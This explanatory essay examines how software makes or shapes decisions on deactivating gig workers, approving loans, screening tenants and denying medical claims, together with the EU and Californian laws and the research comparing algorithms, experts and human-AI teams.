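Customers do much of the evaluating. Suppose an app deactivates drivers whose average over their last 100 ratings falls below 4.6 stars. For a driver with a perfect average, each one-star rating that replaced a five-star one would lower the average by 0.04, so eleven would bring it down to 4.56 and the app would deactivate the driver. A one-star rating counts the same whether the passenger felt unsafe or was annoyed about traffic, a difference that a manager could see by reading the complaints.

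Platforms also deactivate workers' accounts when software flags possible fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers who had lost their Uber accounts this way. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. But the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic, so the dismissals counted as solely automated decisions under the GDPR. In a parallel case, it held that the taxi company Ola had to explain automated decisions such as deductions from drivers' pay.

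The Uber ruling put the burden of proof on Uber, which had the evidence. A driver can't know what happened in a review office in another country, but Uber could have shown who looked at the case, what they considered and how they reached their conclusion. The court didn't decide that the drivers were innocent of fraud, and a proper review might have led to the same result.

Italy's data protection authority has acted twice against Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo. In 2021 it fined the company €2.6 million, partly because riders had no proper way to get a person to intervene when algorithms rated them and affected their access to work. In 2024 it fined the company another €5 million over its handling of data on more than 35,000 riders, including automated account blocks. The second inquiry followed the death of a rider who had a road accident while working. After he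 died, the system sent him a standard message closing his account for breaking the terms of service.

### What Europe reserves for people

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which the European Parliament approved in 2024, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account, or any decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike the general rule in Article 22 of the GDPR, this requirement has no exception for contracts or consent.

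Software may still allocate jobs and set pay, but platforms have to explain how it does so, and workers can ask a person to review significant decisions. The Directive also bars platforms from processing some kinds of data, such as workers' private conversations and emotional state, according to Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025). Platforms may not collect any personal data while someone isn't working or offering to work.

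These rules cover self-employed workers as well as employees. The Directive separately presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform directs and controls the work. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) says that control through an app counts towards this presumption, whatever the contract calls the relationship, and that the platform must then prove the worker is not an employee.

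EU countries had to write all this into national law by 2 December 2026, and most missed the deadline. By late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch, and eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) said on 27 October that no country had fully transposed the directive, so the count may depend on how complete a law must be to qualify, as well as on the date. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*.

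Some late countries already had part of the protection. Spain introduced its own presumption of employment in 2021 and Belgium did so in 2023, according to Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive*. Poland's draft would go beyond the EU minimum. But a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country puts it into national law. If software closes a Berlin courier's account in December 2026, the courier can rely on the GDPR, as the Uber drivers did, but not on the new ban. The Commission can take late governments to court, where they risk fines, but the money would go to the EU budget and not to the courier.

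### California's ban on firing by software alone

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies *primarily* on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

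National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which software examines timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. A reviewer opens the employee's file and finds that the absences were protected leave, so the employer can't use the software's finding to dismiss the employee.

The example works because the reviewer looks at information the software didn't have. But the Act also lets the reviewer corroborate a decision using the same data that produced the output. A reviewer who only rechecked the timecards would find that the employee had been absent, and would confirm the mistake. The reviewer can also rely on customer reviews, so an employer could use bad reviews to corroborate a low score that software calculated from customer ratings.

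The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person checked it, and the employee can ask for a description of the data. However, the Act doesn't define "primarily". An employer that says the software was only one of several factors would owe neither the check nor the notice, and the employee would struggle to show otherwise. The labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the Act, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*.

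The Californian and European laws protect different people:

| | EU Platform Work Directive | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | People who work through digital platforms, including the self-employed | Employees, but not independent contractors |
| Hiring | Software may decide, with duties to explain | Not covered |
| Allocating work and setting pay | Software may decide, with duties to explain and review | Not covered |
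| Dismissal or deactivation | A person must decide | Software can't be the sole basis, and a person must corroborate it if it is the main one |
| Takes effect | When each country passes its own law | 1 July 2027 in most accounts, though one gives 1 January |

SB 947 does not protect a Californian Uber driver whom the company treats as self-employed, although deactivation by an app is the most familiar form of firing by software. Governor Newsom vetoed the 2025 version of the bill, which would have helped such drivers. It covered independent contractors as well as hiring, pay and the assignment of work, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

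### The employers' case

Newsom's reasons for the veto were largely the same as employers'. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that he objected to making businesses send notices about "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought that restrictions on using customer ratings could stop companies from rewarding their best workers. The first objection has some merit. Karasik (2025), in *Robo Boss Rejection*, notes that the bill's definition could have included automated scheduling platforms. Workers who get a notice about every scheduling tool may stop reading the notices and miss an important one.

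Employers' strongest practical argument is the number of cases, but in hiring, the average employer's share of the work looks manageable. Workday processed almost a million job applications a day in 2024. At two minutes each, reading them all would take about 4,200 people working eight hours a day. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so the average is about 87 applications a day each, or just under three hours of reading. Many of those organisations use it only for payroll or accounting, but if a third used it for hiring, each would still need only about one full-time recruiter on average.

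A famous company may get thousands of applications for one vacancy, far more than average, and may well need software to choose which ones a recruiter reads first. Most employers, though, could have someone read every application if they paid for the time. Dismissals are rarer than applications, and a person being dismissed has more to lose than an applicant, so it is harder to argue that nobody has time to review them.

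Employers also argue that software is consistent. A recruiter may judge the fiftieth CV more harshly than the fifth, or favour someone from the same university, while a fixed rule treats identical answers the same way. Workday says that its technology looks only at job qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously, according to HR Dive, but the statement includes no test results. Consistency is an advantage when the criterion is a good one, such as requiring a nurse to have a nursing licence. But software that marks people down for gaps in their work history will also mark down someone who took time off for cancer treatment.

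## Which loans, tenancies and medical claims does software settle?

Hiring software can reject an applicant, but a recruiter normally makes the job offer. An online lender can let software approve or refuse applicants and set the price of the loan. Landlords and health insurers more often say that a person makes the final decision, though that person may have little to do.

### From application to loan

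Upstart runs the application process for loans funded mostly by banks, credit unions and investors. An applicant asks for a rate and gives details such as income. The software combines these details with data from other sources, and a model estimates the risk of default.

The software then turns that risk into a price. Take a one-year loan and suppose, to keep the sums short, that a borrower who defaults repays nothing. If $q$ is the probability of default and $g$ is the return the lender wants, the interest rate $r$ has to satisfy

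$$(1-q)(1+r) = 1+g, \quad\text{so}\quad r = \frac{1+g}{1-q} - 1.$$

To earn a 10% return, the lender has to charge 15.8% to someone with a 5% risk of default and 22.2% to someone with a 10% risk. If it won't charge anyone more than 36%, it has to refuse everyone whose estimated risk is above about 19%.

Software can lead a lender to overcharge borrowers it approves. If the software estimates a borrower's risk of default at 10% when the true risk is 5%, the borrower pays about $64 too much on a $1,000 loan. Few borrowers would complain, because they were approved.

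Other models check the applicant's identity and income and look for signs of fraud, such as *loan stacking* (taking out several loans at once). If nothing looks wrong, the lender can approve the loan immediately. If something doesn't match, the lender can refer the application to an employee, who might ask for a payslip. That employee may only check facts, without reconsidering whether the applicant is a good risk.

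### What Upstart's 91% leaves out

In the first half of 2026, 91% of the loans completed on Upstart's platform were "fully automated", according to its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly report to the US financial regulator. Upstart defines this as requiring no human involvement by the company.

Refusals don't count, because a refused application never becomes a loan. In the second quarter, 19.7% of genuine requests for a rate led to a loan. Of every 100 requests, about 18 became loans with no work by Upstart's staff, 2 became loans with some, and 80 went no further. Some of the 80 applicants turned down an offer or gave up, and others were too risky, but Upstart doesn't publish the split. From 2027 it also plans to stop publishing the share of requests that become loans, which it says no longer reflects how the business performs.

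The 91% also leaves out Upstart's new credit line and any work by other firms' staff. For car and home loans, Upstart counts only the steps up to approval, because local rules and other outside requirements can call for a person before the borrower gets the money. The 91% is an average, and the share varies widely by product. Upstart's *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) put the fully automated share of home loans at "more than one quarter".

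When Upstart's model underestimates risk, whoever funded the loans loses money. Investors bought 61% of the lending in the first half of 2026, and banks and credit unions kept or bought another 31%. Upstart expects the personal loans it arranged from April 2023 to March 2024, and in the last quarter of 2024, to earn less than their target. It can measure this mistake from missed payments, but if the model overestimates someone's risk and the lender refuses them, nobody finds out that they would have repaid.

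### SafeRent and the missing voucher

SafeRent Solutions, an American tenant-screening company, offered landlords reports in which it scored applicants and recommended accepting or declining them. In 2022, renters in Massachusetts brought a class action alleging that the score relied too heavily on credit history and ignored housing vouchers, through which a public authority pays part of a tenant's rent.

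According to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the renters, the authority pays the landlord over 73% of the rent on average. On a $2,000 flat, the landlord would receive about $1,460 from the authority even if the tenant never paid their share of about $540. A history of missed credit card payments may be a reasonable guide to whether someone can pay $2,000 a month, but is much less useful for predicting whether they can pay $540.

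Cohen Milstein says that landlords couldn't adjust the score or make the software count a voucher. A landlord could ignore a low score, but couldn't see what it would have been with the voucher included.

ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports that SafeRent argued it wasn't liable because landlords made the final decision. The renters' lawyers and the US Department of Justice replied that SafeRent's score played a role in who got housing. In July 2023 the court refused to dismiss most of the case, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al*. Workday later tried a similar defence, and the EU's top court rejected one from SCHUFA.

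The parties settled for $2.275 million, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. Because there was no trial, no court has found that the score discriminated. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that for five years, a landlord who wants a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher. If SafeRent develops a new score, a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it, according to Fortune (2024).

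This returns the decision about voucher holders to the landlord. That may not help them much, since a landlord can still see a bad credit record and refuse them for it. SafeRent can also keep scoring other applicants.

### Automatic approval and automatic denial

An automatic approval usually benefits the patient, and the insurer pays if it is a mistake. A wrong denial leaves the patient with a bill or, if the insurer has to agree beforehand (*prior authorisation*), without treatment. In a survey released in 2025, 84% of American commercial insurers said they used AI tools, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. Insurers have consistently said that AI doesn't deny prior authorisation requests.

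Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, signed its denials but reportedly did almost nothing to review them. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, another news organisation, reported on Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Software compares each test or treatment with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepts it. If the two don't match, the software marks the claim for denial and a doctor signs the denial. A former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty denials took ten seconds.

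According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

PxDx often replaced automatic payment rather than a doctor's judgement. Former executives said that Cigna used to pay many small claims without looking at them, because a proper review by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. In a company presentation, it said it was paying every claim for the test "without review", and estimated that PxDx would turn down 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, which wouldn't have covered a proper review. Nobody read the file under either system, but some patients were billed after PxDx denied their claims.

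Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. The point about care is fair, but faster payment doesn't explain the denials. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that it only identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. That may be true of most of those claims, since a test that doesn't fit the diagnosis is often unnecessary. The records showed how fast the doctors worked but didn't show how many of the denials were wrong.

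Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previous deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Few patients reach an outside review, and Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal.

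The Associated Press (2023) reported that patients filed a class action in California in July 2023. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) repeats the figure of 1.2 seconds but cites ProPublica's article as the source, so the complaint is not independent confirmation.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a rehabilitation centre. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the company. Both had been in its Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides government-funded benefits to older people. The families allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to override doctors and wrongly cut off cover, leaving some patients to pay up to $70,000 themselves.

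Much of the case draws on an investigation by the health news site STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the tool projected. If that applied to each patient, an employee would have had less than five hours' leeway on a 20-day projection. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that the families, citing STAT, also allege that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the projections.

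Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, says the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. A spokesperson told Becker's, a healthcare trade publication, that it is a guide to what care a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. This is a good answer if staff could depart from the projection whenever a patient needed more time, but if they risked their jobs by doing so, the tool largely decided coverage, even if the denial letter cited other criteria.

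Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* describes one lawsuit of this kind, in which the plaintiffs claimed that patients had won more than 90% of their appeals against denials and took this as a sign of a high error rate. Even if the figure is right, it covers only the denials that patients appealed. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 50 patients appeal and 45 win. At least 4.5% of the denials were wrong, but nobody has checked the other 950. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate could be well below 90%.

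No court has decided whether the families are right. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of their claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith, according to *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* (Becker's). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents about the tool, which may show how much freedom staff really had. The families have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027, according to the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

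The families also say that members overpaid for their insurance because they expected a proper review of their claims and got nH Predict instead. UnitedHealth wants to argue that customers can't sue over a price filed with a regulator. In August 2026, the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) asked the court to reject that defence because the company had raised it over a year too late.

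### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs itself, rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026. It then introduced the requirement for 13 services in six states under a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Six technology companies, one per state, review the requests with the help of AI. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, software can approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can recommend refusing payment.

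Medicare had good reason to look at some of these services. Its average payment for skin substitutes, which doctors use on wounds that won't heal, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of Medicare's spending on the services in the pilot. But the pilot also covers much more ordinary treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain.

Humata Health handles requests in Oklahoma. Its head told KFF Health News, in an article carried by CBS News, that its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the medical evidence supports approval. The share of all requests is lower. If 70 of every 100 requests deserved approval, the software would approve about 62 immediately. The other 8 would wait for human review with the 30 weak requests, so software that only approves requests can still delay treatment for patients who qualify.

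Medicare promises an answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days, according to records that EFF, an American digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, two of the companies denied over 20,000 requests in total, and one of them, Virtix Health, denied more requests than it approved. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that Medicare has since made Virtix submit a plan for meeting its deadlines. Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, didn't have its software ready in time, so it told Medicare that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready.

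Some of the denials look like simple misreadings. A radiologist in Oklahoma told KFF Health News that he had noted four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial cited numbness. Doctors suspect AI errors, though the head of Humata said he hadn't heard of any. If software made that mistake, the clinician responsible for the denial failed to catch it.

Medicare pays the companies a share of the money it saves when they deny a request, unless an appeal reverses the denial. It pays less if a company's decisions are slow or inaccurate, but EFF found that a low quality score cuts the payment by only 5–10%. A company therefore has a financial reason to deny doubtful requests, and it still gets paid for a wrongful denial that nobody challenges.

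In October 2026 the health researchers Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first results on how the pilot had affected treatment. They compared changes in the six pilot states with those in the rest of the country, using data from 2024 to June 2026. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% in the pilot states and the other affected services by 19.5%. Services that needed no authorisation showed no significant change, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, so the pilot probably caused the fall.

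Neprash said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only have been delayed, because a patient still waiting at the end of June would count as untreated. The comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from that of prior authorisation, which reduces treatment even without AI.

### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

Some states limit by law who may deny care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional decide that care isn't medically necessary. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement. Neither law governs Medicare, which is federal.

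Doctors already signed PxDx's denials, so requiring a doctor's signature wouldn't have stopped it. The important word in the Arizona law is "individually", because signing fifty denials at a time would be hard to reconcile with it. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that even under older rules, doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply.

If insurers properly followed such a rule, it would probably change which claims they denied as well as who read them. At five minutes each, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for 70 doctors. It makes little sense to spend that much of doctors' time refusing claims worth about a hundred dollars each. Cigna might well go back to paying many of them automatically, which would suit patients but could raise premiums.

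### Who pays for a mistake

The table compares the three fields, with medical claims split by whether the decision comes before or after treatment.

| Decision | Who bears a wrong refusal | Who bears a wrong approval | Can anyone undo a refusal in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | The applicant | Mainly the banks and investors that fund it | Often, if another lender says yes |
| Tenancy | The applicant | The landlord | Rarely, once someone else has moved in |
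| Payment after treatment | The patient, who gets the bill | The insurer | Usually, but it can take months |
| Approval before treatment | The patient, who has to wait | The insurer or taxpayers | Only if the patient can safely wait |

In every row, the person who suffers from a wrong refusal has no say over the threshold. Only some of the companies running the software have their own reason to avoid wrong refusals. Upstart does, because about 95% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from fees, most of which it earns by arranging and servicing loans. SafeRent sells reports, so it presumably gets paid whether or not the applicant gets the flat, and the WISeR companies earn money from denials.

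Van Terheyden won his appeal and Cigna paid his $350, so he was no worse off apart from the time and trouble. A successful appeal couldn't undo the harm of delay for Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired postman in Washington state. He asked for a steroid injection under WISeR and waited over seven weeks for approval, after an initial denial. During that time he was in too much pain to leave the house, according to a critical report by the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. The injection worked when he finally got it. A planning document from June 2025 lists services that Medicare might add to the pilot, including cancer treatment and air ambulances.

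## Does software judge better than the people it replaces?

Wrong denials count against software only if the people it replaced would have made fewer. Doctors, recruiters and judges make mistakes too, and researchers were comparing experts with simple formulas long before technology platforms existed.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. The studies typically used outcomes that researchers could check later, such as whether a prisoner would break parole or how well a student would do at university. The expert read the person's file and sometimes met the person. The formula added up a few facts from the file, using weights that a statistician had worked out from earlier cases. In all but one of the studies, the formula was at least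 as accurate as the expert.

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared formulas with experts at making predictions about health and human behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, while the rest were close to ties. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later summary that puts the experts' share at no more than 5%, which is slightly too low. Formulas very often only matched the experts, so it is also a little too strong to say that they beat them. But an employer may still prefer a formula that is only as accurate as an expert, because it costs almost nothing to apply.

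Much of the advantage of formulas over experts comes from consistency. An expert who reads the same file twice may reach different conclusions, while a formula always gives the same answer. Experts can also give too much weight to striking details that predict very little. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse compared with formulas when their information included an interview.

Meehl also described when an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as usual, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, which has no weight for broken legs because they are too rare in past data. The caption on the Al-Shifa video was a fact of this kind. But experts tend to make exceptions too often, and each unnecessary exception loses some of the formula's accuracy.

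Formulas have a weaker record in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that the rules were rarely better than doctors' judgement. Usually one method missed fewer sick patients, but the other wrongly flagged fewer healthy ones. The review covered few studies and tested the rules on their own, so a doctor using a rule might do better than either alone.

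### The outcomes nobody sees

For many decisions, researchers can't count every mistake because they only learn how some of the cases turned out. When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court finds out whether that person comes back for the hearing, but nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have come back. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because only some cases get a label, meaning a known outcome.

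Software is hard to compare with a judge because, if the software would have released someone the judge jailed, there is no outcome to check. A researcher could assume that the jailed defendant would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, but the judge met the defendant and may have noticed something that isn't in the record.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly got round this with data from New York City, where some judges are more lenient than others although they see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 people. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss a court date, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 do. Researchers can use the software to pick the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 and count them as jailed. If 45 of those 100 missed court,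 then 90 of the remaining 800 did, which is 22 fewer than under the strict judge with the same number of people in jail. The researchers know the outcomes for all 800 because the lenient judge released them.

The method lets the software choose additional people to jail, but it can't release anyone the lenient judge jailed, because nobody knows what those people would have done if released.

In a broader simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using software could reduce missed court dates and similar failures by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to about 42% without increasing failures. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges because the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers also did not test the software with judges.

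A judge might reply that the software does better only by its own measure, because judges care about more than missed hearings. The economist Ashesh Rambachan tested a version of this reply on 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that the decisions of at least 32% of judges were "inconsistent with expected utility maximization". Roughly, no consistent view of how bad each kind of error is could explain whom these judges jailed, so they were probably misjudging the risks. Courthouse News concludes that machine learning might help them, which is plausible but goes beyond the finding, since a judge can misjudge risks and still do better than a particular piece of software.

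Lenders and employers also can't see how the applicants they reject would have turned out. If a vendor tests hiring software only on people whom its customers hired, it learns nothing about how well the software would judge rejected applicants. A lender could find out by approving a small random sample of applicants who fall below its threshold and accepting the extra defaults. Content moderation largely avoids this problem because a reviewer can look at a removed post again.

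### Are people and software better together?

In experiments, an expert using a formula usually hasn't done better than both the expert alone and the formula alone, although this ought to happen if formulas are consistent and experts notice unusual facts that formulas leave out. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people working with AI, where a person nearly always made the final decision.

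To compare different tasks, the researchers divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two performed better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give these two examples from one experiment:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
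|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

A company could use the first row to justify either giving its staff the AI, which raises their accuracy by 14 points, or replacing them with it, which would raise accuracy by another 4. The second row is a success for cooperation, since people and AI together made about half as many mistakes as people alone.

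The same pattern held across the experiments. When people were better than the AI, people and AI together outperformed people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone by an average of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

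The type of task also mattered. When the task was to choose from fixed options, as moderators and loan officers do, people and software together did worse than the better of the two alone. In open-ended work, such as writing or making images, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but there were too few results to rule out chance.

Most of that research predates the wide use of chatbots, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that barely overlap with the earlier ones. The results were similar. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task.

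The second number is less reliable than it looks, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest. AI agents also searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. However, the 2024 study reached a similar answer by hand.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think these averages are too pessimistic. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 study and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after each case. A typical participant judged about 30 cases in a single session and never found out which ones they or the AI had got wrong. People were unlikely to learn when to trust the AI under those conditions.

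When participants got feedback, the person and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone. Without feedback, they tended to do slightly worse, but neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 standard deviations with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. The estimated gain is based on only 24 results, and none of the experiments varied the feedback, so feedback may not have caused it.

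Even if Berger and colleagues are right, people in many workplaces get little feedback on their decisions, like participants in the experiments without feedback. A recruiter never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done, and a loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays. Without these outcomes, it is harder to improve human judgement and to test software.

### How counting the same evidence twice favours automation

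A person can also misuse good advice by misunderstanding where it came from. Suppose a disease affects 1 in 1,000 people, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If both do, using different evidence, the chance is 83%. But if both drew the same conclusion from the same X-ray, the second flag adds almost no information, and a doctor who takes it as confirmation will be far too confident.

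This mistake is called *correlation neglect*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), the source of the disease example, models how it affects decisions. In the model, the person and the AI each have some of the facts about a case, and the person combines the AI's estimate with their own as if the two estimates were based on entirely different facts.

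Let $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ be how much the person's facts and the AI's facts reveal, $\tau_0$ how much everyone knew beforehand, and $\lambda$ the share of the AI's facts that the person already has. The expected squared errors are

$$L_{\text{person}}=\frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_H},\qquad L_{\text{AI}}=\frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_A},\qquad L_{\text{both}}=\frac{1}{T}+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2},$$

where $T=\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$. The last fraction is the penalty for overlap, and it disappears if the person and the AI have no facts in common.

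Suppose the person has 10 facts and the AI has 20, including 8 that the person also has. If 10 facts are worth 1 unit and everyone starts with 1 unit, then $\tau_0=1$, $\tau_H=1$, $\tau_A=2$ and $\lambda=8/20=0.4$.

| Who decides | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.500 |
| The person with the AI, counting shared facts twice | 0.350 |
| The AI alone | 0.333 |
| The person with the AI, allowing for shared facts | 0.327 |

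The AI greatly improves the person's estimate, but the result is still slightly worse than the AI's own estimate, as in the hotel experiment. Someone who allowed for the facts they share with the AI would improve on its estimate, because they have two facts the AI lacks. Amin and colleagues prove that in their model, whenever automation beats a person with AI, it is because the person combines the evidence badly. But if people keep making this mistake while AI improves, AI alone eventually does better than a person with AI.

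In the model, AI can also make a person's decisions worse. This happens if the person already has more than half of the AI's facts and the AI isn't yet very good. The person then gets little new information and a lot of false confirmation.

This doesn't mean employers should keep a person in every decision. In the example, even a perfect reviewer cuts the AI's error by only 2%, and the model leaves out the reviewer's wages. People also have other failings, including automation bias, that better arithmetic wouldn't correct. On this account, the most useful reviewer knows things the software doesn't.

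### When an AI conducts the job interview

Software can also gather new information and leave the decision to a person. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with about 70,000 applicants for real jobs. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), these were entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, and the AI belonged to the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a voice AI, to be interviewed by a person, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whom to hire.

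Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would go worse than human ones. Instead, the AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more applicants starting work and 17% more still in the job after 30 days, according to the August 2025 abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025).

The last two figures are almost the same, so people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to stay for a month as those hired after a human one. The AI interviews led recruiters to hire more people, apparently without lowering the standard. Human interviews had probably led recruiters to reject some applicants who would have done the job well enough. A month is a short time, though, and staying in a job is only a rough sign of doing it well.

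eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and that recruiters took roughly twice as long to review them. Applicants rated the AI as much less natural, yet nearly four in five of those who had the choice picked it.

In the experiment covered by Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, the AI got applicants to reveal signals that matter for hiring, and recruiters evaluated the applicants. That is more accurate than the article's description of the AI as better than people at detecting those signals. The experiment is strong evidence that software can replace an interviewer for this kind of job, but it didn't test whether software could replace the person who decides whom to hire.

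### AI reviews of scientific papers

Peer reviewers evaluate scientific papers by looking for mistakes and advising journals on whether to publish them. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared AI reviews with reviews from rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to comment on drafts before submission. Times Higher Education reports that King and Worthington took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a matching review for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 picked the AI review every time. Three former journal editors preferred the AI review in 87% of the pairs they judged.

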